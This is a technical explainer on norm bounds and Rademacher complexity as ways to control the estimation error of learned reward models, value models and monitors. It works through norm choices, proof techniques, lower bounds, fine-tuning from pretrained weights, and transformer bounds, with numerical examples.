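# Norm bounds as complexity control for learned reward models, value models and monitors

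## Reward models, value models and monitors as functions learned from samples

A norm bound is a limit on the size of a neural network's weights, and is an alternative to limiting their number. It comes from statistical learning theory, which relates a model's error on the data it learned from to its error on new data. Norm bounds could be applied to three kinds of network that developers use to train and supervise AI systems. A reward model scores an output, a value model predicts how much reward is still to come, and a monitor flags inputs, outputs or internal activations that have some property of interest. In each case, developers cannot write down the function they want, so they fit a network to a finite sample of its values. A network large enough to learn a complicated function can usually also memorise noise in the sample, such as a careless rater's mistakes. A norm bound limits how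 much of that noise the network can fit.

### The three components

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual way to build a reward model, which is to attach a linear head to a language model. The language model computes a vector $h(x,y)$, its final hidden state at the last token of a prompt $x$ followed by a completion $y$. The head is a single vector of weights $w$, and the reward is the number $r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y)$.

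The training data are choices. A person sees two completions of the same prompt and picks one, so the data contain no scores at all, and the developers need a rule that links scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each item a positive strength $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and sets

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

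The Bradley–Terry loss on one comparison, with chosen completion $y_c$ and rejected completion $y_r$, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the network scores two completions 2 and 1. It then gives the higher-scoring one a 73% chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.31 if the rater prefers that completion and 1.31 if the rater prefers the other. Adding 100 to both scores changes nothing, because the probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the scores.

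A value model takes a state, which for a language model is the prompt plus the text so far, and predicts the expected sum of future rewards, $V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t} r_k \mid s_t]$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The model is trained by regression, usually with squared error. The target is commonly either the return, which is the total reward that actually followed, or the next reward plus the model's own discounted prediction one step later, $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$. In the second case, if the model predicts 4 now, the next reward is 1, the next prediction is 5 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is 5.5 and the squared error is 2.25. Because this target includes the model's own prediction, it changes whenever the weights change. Returns change too, though more slowly. Lambert points out that they come from the current policy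 (the system in training), so they change as the policy changes.

A monitor is the simplest of the three. It takes a text or a vector of activations and outputs a probability $p$ that the property is present. Its training data are examples with a label $y$ of 1 or 0, and the usual loss is cross-entropy, $-y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$. For a positive example, the loss is 0.11 if the monitor outputs 0.9 and 2.30 if it outputs 0.1. The Bradley–Terry loss is cross-entropy with the score difference as the input to $\sigma$ and a label that is always 1, which is why much of the theory of classifiers also applies to reward models. All three losses can become arbitrarily large, but when the input to $\sigma$ changes by one unit, cross-entropy and the Bradley–Terry loss change by at most 1, whereas squared error changes increasingly fast as the prediction moves away from its target.

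### Risk, and the two parts of excess risk

All three fit one description. There is an unknown distribution of examples $(X,Y)$, a loss $\ell$, and a function $f$ to choose. The population risk is the expected loss on a fresh example, and the training risk is the average over the $n$ examples in hand:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)], \qquad \hat R_n(f) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

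Developers can compute only $\hat R_n$. The difference $R(f) - \hat R_n(f)$ is the generalisation gap. (Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, also give "excess risk" as a name for this gap. Most of the literature reserves that phrase for something else, which comes next.)

A function class $\mathcal F$ is the set of functions that training may choose from, for instance everything that one architecture can compute with weights under a given norm. Write $R^*$ for the lowest risk that any function at all could reach. The excess risk of the trained function $\hat f$ then splits in two, as *KKL Observer Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems via Physics-Informed Learning* (2025), a paper on control theory, sets out:

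$$R(\hat f) - R^* = \underbrace{R(\hat f) - \inf_{f\in\mathcal F}R(f)}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}R(f) - R^*}_{\text{approximation error}}.$$

Estimation error arises because the sample is finite. More data will not reduce approximation error, which does not depend on the sample.

With preference data, both $R^*$ and the approximation error can be above zero. Suppose raters compare three completions, A, B and C, and prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.75. A predictor that could treat every pair separately would output 0.75 for these preferences and have an average loss of 0.56. This is $R^*$, the loss that no predictor can remove because raters disagree. A reward model has to give each completion a single score, and by symmetry its loss is lowest when all three scores are equal. It then predicts 0.5 for every pair and has an average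 loss of 0.69. The difference of 0.13 is approximation error, which collecting more comparisons would not reduce.

Estimation error is the part that a norm bound is meant to control. Let $f_{\mathcal F}$ be the best function in the class, and let $\hat f$ have the lowest training risk. Then

$$R(\hat f) - R(f_{\mathcal F}) = [R(\hat f) - \hat R_n(\hat f)] + [\hat R_n(\hat f) - \hat R_n(f_{\mathcal F})] + [\hat R_n(f_{\mathcal F}) - R(f_{\mathcal F})].$$

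The middle bracket is zero or negative because $\hat f$ minimises the training risk. Each of the other brackets is at most the largest gap between risk and training risk in the class, so the estimation error is at most twice that gap. *A Case of Exponential Convergence Rates for SVM* (2022) calls this kind of bound highly suboptimal, since it controls one function's error using the largest gap in the whole class, but adds that for any class there is some distribution on which only the constants can improve. The same paper describes a trade-off in which a larger class makes it easier to believe that the target function is nearly in it, but raises the estimation bound. In practice, an optimiser only approximately minimises the training risk, which adds a further error that *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) lists separately.

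If the developers fix one function before seeing the sample and the loss is 0 or 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, puts the gap below $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 5\%$, that is 1.2 percentage points. This bound applies to a held-out test set, but in training the function is chosen after the data is seen. If it is chosen from a list of a million functions, adding up the chances that each one has a large gap raises the bound on the largest gap only to 2.9 points, because the number of functions enters through its logarithm. A neural network with real-valued weights can represent infinitely many functions, so counting them no longer gives a bound.

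### Rademacher complexity

The replacement for counting is to ask how well the class can fit pure noise. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, define the empirical Rademacher complexity of a class on points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ as

$$\hat{\mathcal R}_n(\mathcal F) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \epsilon_i f(x_i)\right],$$

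where each $\epsilon_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ by a fair coin toss. Toss the coins, find the function that agrees best with them, record the agreement, and average over all tosses.

We can do the calculation by hand with two functions on two points. Let $f$ output $+1$ on both points, and let $g$ output $+1$ on the first and $-1$ on the second.

| Coin signs | Agreement of $f$ | Agreement of $g$ | Best |
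|---|---|---|---|
| $+1, +1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $+1, -1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $-1, +1$ | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| $-1, -1$ | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The average of the last column is 0.5. A class with only $f$ in it scores 0, because a single function agrees with noise no better than chance. A class with all four sign patterns scores 1, the maximum for outputs between $-1$ and $1$. If $f$ and $g$ output $\pm3$ instead of $\pm1$, the average triples to 1.5. It grows in proportion to the size of the outputs, which is how the size of the weights affects it.

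*Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) puts an absolute value around the sum and a factor of 2 in front, so the same two functions score 2 under its definition. Because conventions differ, constants from different papers can't be compared without checking which definition each paper uses.

Their paper also links Rademacher complexity to risk. The proof introduces a hypothetical second sample of the same size. The population risk is the expected average loss on that sample, so the gap between population and training risk is the expected difference between the average losses on the two samples. Swapping an example with its counterpart flips the sign of one term in this difference and leaves the distribution unchanged, so each term can be multiplied by a random sign. Bounding the two samples' terms separately introduces a factor of 2. For losses between 0 and 1,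 with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the class has a risk of at most its training risk, plus twice the expected Rademacher complexity of the losses, plus $\sqrt{8\ln(2/\delta)/n}$. The last term is 0.054 for 10,000 examples and $\delta = 5\%$.

### Norms and the Lipschitz constant

One matrix serves for all the definitions:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0\\ 4 & 5\end{pmatrix}.$$

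The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For $A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$, it is $\sqrt{9+16+25} = \sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector. $A$ stretches vectors most in the direction $(1,1)$. It sends $(1,1)$, of length $\sqrt2$, to $(3,9)$, of length $\sqrt{90}$, so its spectral norm is $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.71$. It sends the perpendicular vector $(1,-1)$ to $(3,-1)$, a stretch of only $\sqrt5$. The squares of these two stretches sum to 50, the squared Frobenius norm. For every matrix, the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared stretches in perpendicular directions like these, and the squared spectral norm is the largest term in that sum, so the Frobenius norm is always at least as large as the spectral norm.

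The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. For the map $x \mapsto Ax$ it is the spectral norm, 6.71. Adding a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, after the matrix cannot increase it. The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of its layers' constants, so for two such layers it is at most $45$.

The product norm likewise multiplies the norms of the layers. With Frobenius norms and no bias terms, the two-layer network has a product norm of 50. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) includes the biases by giving every layer except the last the norm $\sqrt{\|A_\ell\|_F^2 + \|b_\ell\|^2 + 1}$, where $b_\ell$ is the bias vector and the 1 comes from a constant input that carries the bias. This gives 50.5 for the same network with zero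 biases. The norm budget $K$ is the largest product norm the developers allow.

### From the number of weights to their size

The older approach tied the number of examples a network needs to its number of weights, as in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (Baum and Haussler, 1988). Such results use the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. It tends to grow with the number of parameters. Hardt and Recht bound the generalization gap by $\sqrt{(\mathrm{VC}\,\ln n + \ln(1/\delta))/n}$.

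They also report an image classifier with 1,649,402 parameters and 50,000 training images. Putting the parameter count in place of the VC dimension gives a bound of about 19 on a gap that cannot exceed 1. Trained without regularisation, the actual network made no errors on its training set and classified 85.75% of test images correctly. The bound is vacuous, and a better constant would not fix it. In another experiment they describe, the same kind of network reached zero training loss on random labels, with test accuracy of 10%, the same as guessing. A class that can fit every labelling of its sample has the maximum Rademacher complexity, so a guarantee based only on the architecture cannot give a non-trivial bound.

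Linear functions show the way out. Let $f(x) = w\cdot x$ with $\|w\| \le M$ and $\|x_i\| \le B$. The best $w$ for a given set of coin tosses points along $\sum_i\epsilon_i x_i$, so

$$\hat{\mathcal R}_n = \frac{M}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n \epsilon_i x_i\Big\| \le \frac{M}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i\|^2} \le \frac{MB}{\sqrt n}.$$

The first inequality holds because the cross terms $\epsilon_i\epsilon_j\, x_i\cdot x_j$ average to zero. The bound does not depend on the number of coordinates of $w$. With $M=1$, $B=10$ and 10,000 examples, it is 0.1 whether the hidden state has a hundred entries or a hundred thousand. The bound applies to a monitor that is one linear layer on frozen activations, and to a reward head on a language model whose other weights stay fixed.

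Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, extended the idea to networks with several layers and focused on the size of the weights rather than their number. The conference version, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, considers sigmoid networks, whose units have bounded outputs, and limits the summed magnitude of the weights into each unit to $A$. An example counts as "distinctly correct" if the network's output has the right sign and at least some chosen magnitude. The misclassification rate is then at most the share of training examples that are not distinctly correct, plus a term of order $(cA)^{\ell(\ell+1)/2}\sqrt{(\log d)/n}$, for $\ell$ layers, $d$ inputs and a constant $c$. Layers can be any width, but the bound grows quickly with depth. With $A = 2$, and leaving $c$ aside, the leading factor is 8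 for two layers and 32,768 for five. Later bounds for deep networks grow much more slowly with depth.

Bartlett took the result as support for weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. In the image experiment, however, Hardt and Recht report that a penalty on the squared weights raised test accuracy only from 85.75% to 86.03%, and lowered it from 89.31% to 89.05% when training also used randomly cropped images. The explicit penalty therefore does not explain why that network generalised. Norms may still matter, because gradient-based training tends by itself towards low-norm solutions among the many that fit the data. Huang and colleagues base their case for measuring complexity by norm on this finding. Hardt and Recht prove this tendency for linear models and call the general theory elusive.

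### Three assumptions

Norm-based guarantees of this kind need independent examples, which preference data often are not. Lambert reports that labellers for OpenAI's InstructGPT project ranked 4 to 9 completions per prompt, giving 6 to 36 strongly correlated comparisons. When the developers shuffled these into the dataset as separate examples, the reward model overfitted. A thousand prompts with 9 completions each give 36,000 comparisons, but if all the comparisons for a prompt carried no more information than one, the effective $n$ would be 1,000 and every $1/\sqrt n$ term would be six times larger. Value models have the same problem when they are trained on successive states of one episode, which are also correlated.

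They also require the same distribution in training and in use. Baum and Haussler state this as a premise. Hardt and Recht warn that models which generalise well in this narrow sense can fail dramatically after small changes in the environment. For reward and value models, the training procedure itself causes such a change, because the policy they help to train produces different outputs as it improves. This can lead to over-optimisation.

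The remaining assumption is that some function in the class comes close to the target function. Huang and colleagues justify this by assuming that the target, or each of the simple parts that compose it, is smooth to a stated degree. Whether a preference or a monitored property is this smooth is an empirical question, and in some simple cases it looks doubtful. For example, a right and a wrong solution to an arithmetic problem may differ in only one digit. If their representations at the input of the trained layers are 0.1 apart and their scores should differ by 5, the network needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 50. Its product norm must then also be at least 50, so no network within a budget of $K = 20$ can give both solutions the right scores.

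## Choosing a norm and deriving the bound

For a linear model with weights of length at most $M$ and inputs of length at most $B$, the bound is $MB/\sqrt n$, so doubling $M$ requires four times as many examples to keep the bound the same. A deep network has a matrix at each layer instead of a single weight vector, and several matrix norms equal ordinary length when the matrix has only one row. Extending the linear bound to deep networks requires choosing one of these norms, and the choice can change the resulting bound by many orders of magnitude.

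### Peeling off the layers

Take networks of depth $d$ with a single output,

$$f(x) = W_d\,\phi(W_{d-1}\,\phi(\cdots\phi(W_1x))),$$

where $\phi$ is the ReLU and $W_j$ has Frobenius norm at most $M_j$. The norm budget is $K = M_1M_2\cdots M_d$.

The natural proof removes one layer at a time, starting at the output. Write $g(x)$ for the vector that enters the last ReLU. Once the coins have landed, the best $W_d$ points along $\sum_i \epsilon_i\phi(g(x_i))$, just as in the linear case, so

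$$\mathbb{E}\sup_f \frac1n\sum_i \epsilon_i f(x_i) \;\le\; M_d\,\mathbb{E}\sup_g\Big\|\frac1n\sum_i\epsilon_i\phi(g(x_i))\Big\| \;\le\; 2M_d\,\mathbb{E}\sup_g\Big\|\frac1n\sum_i\epsilon_i g(x_i)\Big\|.$$

The second inequality removes the ReLU using Ledoux and Talagrand's contraction principle. Under this principle, passing a class's outputs through a function that has Lipschitz constant 1 and maps zero to zero does not make the class better at matching random signs. For a plain sum, this step adds no constant factor. But here the sum is inside a norm, which is large when the sum is large in either direction, and bounding the two directions separately doubles the result.

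The remaining expression has the same form with one layer fewer, so the argument repeats. Each repetition introduces another factor of 2, and after $d$ layers the bound is of order $2^dKB/\sqrt n$. Golowich and colleagues trace this bound to Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro's 2015 paper *Norm-based capacity control in neural networks*, and note that the factor of 2 in each step is generally unavoidable.

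The width of the layers does not appear in the bound because the Frobenius norm limits the total squared length of the weight vectors in a layer. The squared length of a layer's contribution is a sum over its units, and each unit's term is proportional to the squared length of its weight vector. The worst case therefore puts all of the allowed norm on one unit, so a layer with 4,096 units can match noise no better than a layer with one.

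Golowich and colleagues keep the factors of 2 but move them inside a logarithm. By Jensen's inequality, the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponential, so for any $\lambda>0$

$$n\hat{\mathcal R}_n \;\le\; \frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}\sup_f\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_i\epsilon_if(x_i)\Big) \;\le\; \frac1\lambda\ln\Big(2^d\,\mathbb{E}\exp\Big(\lambda K\Big\|\sum_i\epsilon_ix_i\Big\|\Big)\Big).$$

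The second step is the same peeling, now carried out inside the exponential. The factor $2^d$ contributes only $d\ln2/\lambda$. The average of $\|\sum_i\epsilon_ix_i\|$ is at most $B\sqrt n$, by the calculation for linear functions. Flipping one coin changes $K\|\sum_i\epsilon_ix_i\|$ by at most $2KB$, so its fluctuations are no wider than those of a normal distribution with variance $K^2B^2n$, and they contribute at most $\lambda K^2B^2n/2$. Altogether,

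$$n\hat{\mathcal R}_n \le \frac{d\ln 2}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda K^2B^2n}{2} + KB\sqrt n.$$

A larger $\lambda$ shrinks the first term and inflates the second. The best choice is $\lambda = \sqrt{2d\ln2}/(KB\sqrt n)$, which gives

$$\hat{\mathcal R}_n \le \frac{B\,\big(\sqrt{2\ln 2\cdot d}+1\big)\prod_{j=1}^d M_j}{\sqrt n}.$$

Suppose that $B=1$, $n=100{,}000$ and every layer has Frobenius norm 2. At depth 3, the product is 8 and the bound is about 0.077. At depth 30, the product is about a billion and the bound is about $2.5\times10^7$. The explicit depth factor grows only from 3.0 to 7.4, so nearly all of the increase comes from the product. If the score differences that matter are around 1, the bound at depth 30 is far too large to be useful, even though it is only about 2% of the possible range of outputs, which can be as large as a billion. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about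 $6\times10^{21}$ examples.

The proof needs an activation for which $\phi(\alpha z)=\alpha\phi(z)$ whenever $\alpha\ge0$. The ReLU has this property, but GELU and SiLU, smoother activations that are common in language models, do not. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (Magen and Shamir, 2023) proves a Frobenius bound for any Lipschitz activation that acts on each unit separately, but that bound has an extra product of spectral norms and a factor of $d(\ln n)^{3(d-1)/2}$. For three layers and 100,000 examples, the power of the logarithm is about 1,500, which is larger than $\sqrt n\approx316$.

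### Can the depth factor go?

A simple case suggests that the remaining $\sqrt d$ is an artefact of the proof. A ReLU network with one unit in every layer computes $\phi(w\cdot x)$ for some vector $w$ whose length is at most the product of the layers' norms, so its complexity is of order $KB/\sqrt n$ at any depth.

Golowich and colleagues extend this to general networks by comparing two norms. The Frobenius norm of a matrix equals its spectral norm only when the matrix has rank one, meaning it sends all vectors perpendicular to some direction to zero. Suppose the product of the layers' Frobenius norms is at most $K$ and the product of their spectral norms is at least $\Gamma$. The ratio $K/\Gamma$ then limits how far the layers can collectively be from rank one, so in a deep enough network at least one early layer must be close to rank one. Replacing that layer with a rank-one matrix barely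 changes the function. The later layers then receive only a single number from the earlier ones, and they act as a Lipschitz function of that number, which adds little complexity.

Ignoring logarithmic factors in $n$, the resulting bound is of order $KB\sqrt{\ln(K/\Gamma)}/n^{1/4}$, which does not depend explicitly on depth or width. It shrinks more slowly than the other bound as $n$ grows. With 100,000 examples, $n^{1/4}$ is about 18, so this bound is the smaller of the two only for networks several hundred layers deep.

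Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, keeps the faster $1/\sqrt n$ rate. He applies the peeling argument to successive blocks of layers and uses the spectral norms to limit the fluctuations at the end of each block. Let $R_k$ be the product of the first $k$ spectral norms divided by the product of the first $k$ Frobenius norms, with $R_0=1$. The bound is

$$\hat{\mathcal R}_n \le \frac{15\,BK}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{R_0+R_1+\cdots+R_{d-1}}.$$

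If every layer has Frobenius norm 2 and spectral norm 1, the sum stays below 2 at any depth. But with the constant of 15, the factor multiplying $KB/\sqrt n$ is about 21, compared with 7.4 in the earlier bound at depth 30, so Sellke's bound is smaller only beyond about 295 layers. Both bounds also contain the same product of Frobenius norms that caused the problem at depth 30.

### The spectral bound

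The spectral norm is the smaller of the two, so a product of spectral norms looks like an obvious improvement. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, prove a bound of this kind for classifiers, with a correction term. The network has one output per class, and the margin of an example is the output for the correct class minus the largest other output. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every network and every margin $\theta>0$ at once, the error rate on new data is at most the share of training examples with margin $\theta$ or less, plus a term of order

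$$\frac{B\,R\,\ln h}{\theta\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},\qquad R = \prod_{j=1}^d\|W_j\|\left(\sum_{j=1}^d\left(\frac{\|W_j-W_j^0\|_{\text{rows}}}{\|W_j\|}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

Here $h$ is the largest width, $\|W\|$ is the spectral norm, and $\|W\|_{\text{rows}}$ is the sum of the row lengths, usually written $\|W^\top\|_{2,1}$. The formula assumes activations with Lipschitz constant 1 and omits further logarithmic factors. Developers can choose any reference matrices $W_j^0$, as long as they fix them before seeing the data. Bartlett and colleagues suggest zero for a plain network and the identity for a residual network, whose layers each add a change to their input. The bound holds for every network at once, so developers can train without a constraint and compute $R$ afterwards.

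The proof again relies on counting functions. A cover at scale $\eta$ is a finite list of functions such that every function in the class is within $\eta$ of some function on the list, measured on the sample. The logarithm of the list's length then replaces the logarithm of the number of functions used for a finite class.

For one layer, the list comes from Maurey's sparsification lemma. Under this lemma, an average of a few simple matrices can approximate any matrix of limited norm. If the layer's norm is at most $a$ and its input data has total size $b$, about $a^2b^2/\eta^2$ simple matrices are enough for an error of $\eta$. Each is chosen from a collection with twice as many matrices as the layer has entries, so the bound depends on the width only through a logarithm.

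Bartlett and colleagues then replace the layers one by one, from the input onwards, by members of their lists. If the error before layer $j$ is $e_{j-1}$ and the replacement introduces an error of $\eta_j$, the error afterwards satisfies

$$e_j \le \|W_j\|\,e_{j-1}+\eta_j.$$

The spectral norms of all later layers therefore multiply an error made in an early layer, which is why the bound contains a product of spectral norms. The length of the list for the whole network is the product of the lengths of the separate lists, so the logarithms of the lengths add. Dividing the permitted error among the layers in the way that minimizes this sum produces the powers of $2/3$. Dudley's entropy integral, a standard formula that combines the list lengths at all scales, turns the result into a bound on Rademacher complexity.

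### The same matrix under different norms

The identity matrix of width 4,096 leaves its input unchanged, yet its norms range from 1 to 4,096. In the table, "largest row sum" means the largest sum of absolute values in any row. Every entry of the rotation in the second line is $1/64$ or $-1/64$, and the matrix in the third has a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere.

| Matrix | Spectral | Frobenius | Sum of row lengths | Largest row sum |
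|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | 64 | 4,096 | 1 |
| Dense rotation | 1 | 64 | 4,096 | 64 |
| Single entry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Golowich and colleagues also give a bound for the last column. It is $2B\sqrt{d+1+\ln p}/\sqrt n$ times the product of the layers' largest row sums, where the input has $p$ coordinates of size at most $B$. It holds for any activation that has Lipschitz constant 1 and maps zero to zero. The next table gives the factor that multiplies $B/\sqrt n$ in each bound when every layer has the same norms as the identity matrix. The spectral column uses zero reference matrices and omits constants and logarithms.

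| Depth | Frobenius | Spectral with correction | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 139 | 4,096 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 800,000 | 21,000 | 7.0 |
| 30 | $10^{55}$ | 670,000 | 12.5 |

With 100,000 examples and $B=1$, the row-sum bound at depth 30 is 0.04, while the spectral bound is above 2,000. Replacing the identity with the dense rotation raises the row sum to 64 per layer, which makes the last column about as bad as the first. No norm is best in every case. The Frobenius norm suits a shallow network, or one whose layers act mainly in a few directions. The row sum needs sparse weights, which training does not usually produce unless developers encourage sparsity. The spectral bound is most useful when the network is deep and its layers stay close to a good reference.

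### What no proof can remove

The spectral bound would be far more useful without its correction term, but some correction is necessary, as a small example shows. The example has 4,096 inputs. The $i$-th input has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and the loss on it depends only on the $i$-th output. A diagonal matrix with entries of $+1$ and $-1$ has spectral norm 1 and can match any sequence of random signs, so the class of such matrices has the maximum Rademacher complexity, 1. If the Frobenius norm may be at most 1, the best diagonal entries are $\pm1/64$ and the complexity is $1/64$.

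Golowich and colleagues prove the general version for networks of width $h$. If only the spectral norms are limited, there are data and a Lipschitz loss for which the complexity is at least of order $\sqrt h$ times the product of the norms times $B/\sqrt n$. With Frobenius norms the factor of $\sqrt h$ disappears, and the lower bound matches the upper one apart from the depth factor. For more than one layer, their construction uses an activation that mixes the units together, so the proof does not cover ordinary ReLU networks of that depth.

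Magen and Shamir show that adding a limit on the Frobenius norm of the first layer alone makes the number of examples needed finite at any depth and width. But if that norm and the product of the other layers' spectral norms are both 1, reaching a complexity of 0.1 requires about $10^{100}$ examples, assuming an unspecified constant in the exponent is 1.

A product over layers is also hard to avoid. Bartlett and colleagues show that ReLU networks whose spectral norms multiply to at most $r$ have a complexity of at least order $rB/\sqrt n$, because such networks can represent linear functions with weight vectors of length up to about $r$. A bound cannot replace the product of the norms with the norm of the matrices' product, which can be much smaller. For example, if the first layer sends a number $x$ to the pair $(x,-x)$ and the second adds the two entries, the matrices multiply to zero,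 but with a ReLU between them the network computes $|x|$.

These results concern the worst function in a class when only its norms are known. A trained network may be much better behaved than the worst one with the same norms, so a bound that used more information about the network could be smaller.

### Rescaling

Different weights can define the same function. Because the ReLU satisfies $\phi(\alpha z)=\alpha\phi(z)$ for $\alpha>0$, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and the next layer's by $1/10$ changes no output. If both layers started with a Frobenius norm of 7.07, their norms would become 70.7 and 0.707. The sum of squared weights, which ordinary weight decay penalises, would rise from 100 to about 5,000, while the product of the norms would stay at 50. A measure of complexity should not change when the function stays the same, which is a reason to bound the product of the norms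 instead of the sum of squared weights.

Some rescalings change the product without changing the function. Suppose a network has two hidden units, the first layer is the identity, and the second layer adds the two units. Its product norm is 2. Multiplying the weights into one unit by 10 and the weight out of it by $1/10$ raises the product to 10.1 but does not change the function. Huang and colleagues' version of the norm, which adds 1 inside the square root for the bias, can change even when whole layers are rescaled. For the two-layer network with a value of 50.5, dividing the first layer's weights by 10 and multiplying the second layer's by 10 raises it to 86.6. When a network exceeds its budget, a different set of weights may therefore give the same function within the budget, and developers can look for one before concluding that the function is too complex.

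### Distance from the pretrained weights

A reward model usually starts from a pretrained language model, so its weight matrices are already large before training on preference data begins. Measuring their norms from zero therefore counts the pretrained weights as capacity to fit noise in that data.

For a linear function, a short calculation shows why that is wrong. Write the trained weights as $w_0+v$, where $w_0$ is the starting point and $\|v\|\le\Delta$. Then

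$$\mathbb{E}\sup_{\|v\|\le\Delta}\frac1n\sum_i\epsilon_i(w_0+v)\cdot x_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1n\sum_i\epsilon_i\,w_0\cdot x_i\Big]+\mathbb{E}\sup_{\|v\|\le\Delta}\frac1n\sum_i\epsilon_i\,v\cdot x_i \le \frac{\Delta B}{\sqrt n}.$$

The first term on the right is zero, as it is for any single fixed function, so the bound depends on the distance $\Delta$ and not on the size of $w_0$. The argument requires $w_0$ to be independent of the sample. This independence fails if the pretraining data contained the same comparisons with their labels.

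Magen and Shamir show that the same does not hold in general for matrices. They discuss random initialisation, but their mathematics applies to any fixed starting matrix $W_0$. They study functions $f(Wx)$ with $\|x\|\le1$, where $f$ has Lipschitz constant 1 and the Frobenius distance $\|W-W_0\|_F$ is at most 1. They prove that for any number of points $m$ and any gap $\eta$ up to $1/4$, there are a starting matrix with a spectral norm of only $2\sqrt2\,\eta$ and a fixed $f$ for which the class can produce every pattern of high and low outputs on $m$ points, with each output at least $\eta$ away from a common threshold.

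In the construction, $W_0x_i$ encodes the index $i$, and a small change to the matrix makes $Wx_i$ also encode the complete list of desired labels. The function $f$ then returns the $i$-th label. The matrix needs $2m$ rows for $m$ points, so a matrix of width 4,096 can handle 2,048 points. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that holds at every size, but it doesn't imply that a given network can memorise 100,000 comparisons. Also, $f$ is very unlike a normal activation, because its output depends on all the units together.

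A class can fail this test and still be learnable. Magen and Shamir note that if the loss is convex in $Wx$ with Lipschitz constant $L$, stochastic gradient descent (which updates the weights one example at a time) reaches, on average, a loss within $\Delta L/\sqrt n$ of that of the best matrix in the class, whatever $W_0$ and the dimensions are. They also prove that convexity is not enough to make the bound on the class as a whole hold. The convex case includes a linear head with several outputs on a frozen network, such as a monitor that sorts text into many categories. The guarantee for such a head comes from the algorithm, and no bound on the complexity of the class could provide it.

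Their positive result for networks covers those with one hidden layer and a smooth activation applied to each unit. The number of examples required depends on the distance $\Delta$ and the spectral norm of $W_0$, but not on the Frobenius norm of $W_0$ or the width. Suppose that $W_0$ is the 4,096-wide identity, fine-tuning moves it by 0.5, inputs have length 4, the output weights have length 1, and the activation's Lipschitz and smoothness constants are both 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the theorem requires about 62,500 examples to reach a complexity of 0.1. If distance is measured from zero instead, the same weights have a Frobenius norm of up to 64.5, and the theorem requires about 27 million examples.

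Magen and Shamir leave deeper networks with a non-zero starting point as an open problem. The bound of Bartlett and colleagues covers them by using reference matrices, but it measures the distance from those matrices by the sum of row lengths. Suppose again that each of 30 identity layers moves by a Frobenius distance of 0.5. If the change is spread evenly over the rows, the sum of row lengths is 32 for each layer, and the spectral bound for 100,000 examples falls from over 2,000 to about 17. If the change is confined to one row, the bound is about 0.26. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms and assume that the spectral norms stay at 1. If fine-tuning raised each norm to 1.1, their product would grow from 1 to about 17.

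### Transformers

Most reward models and many monitors are transformers, which the bounds so far do not cover. In an attention layer, each token's vector becomes a weighted average over all tokens, with weights computed from the tokens. For an input matrix $X$ with one row per token, the output is $\mathrm{softmax}(XW_{QK}X^\top)XW_V$, where the softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Peeling fails because the input appears three times and the softmax mixes tokens. Covering arguments still work, since they need only a limit on how much each layer can magnify an error.

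The strongest recent result is in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026). The paper compares its bound with those of Edelman and colleagues (2022) and Trauger and Tewari (2024), which both contain a factor of $C^d d^{3/2}$, where $d$ is the number of layers and $C$ depends on the layers' spectral norms and Lipschitz constants. With $C=2$ and 30 layers, $C^d$ alone is about a billion. Edelman and colleagues multiply the full factor by the sum of the column lengths, and Trauger and Tewari multiply it by the sum of the absolute values of all entries. Both sums typically grow with width.

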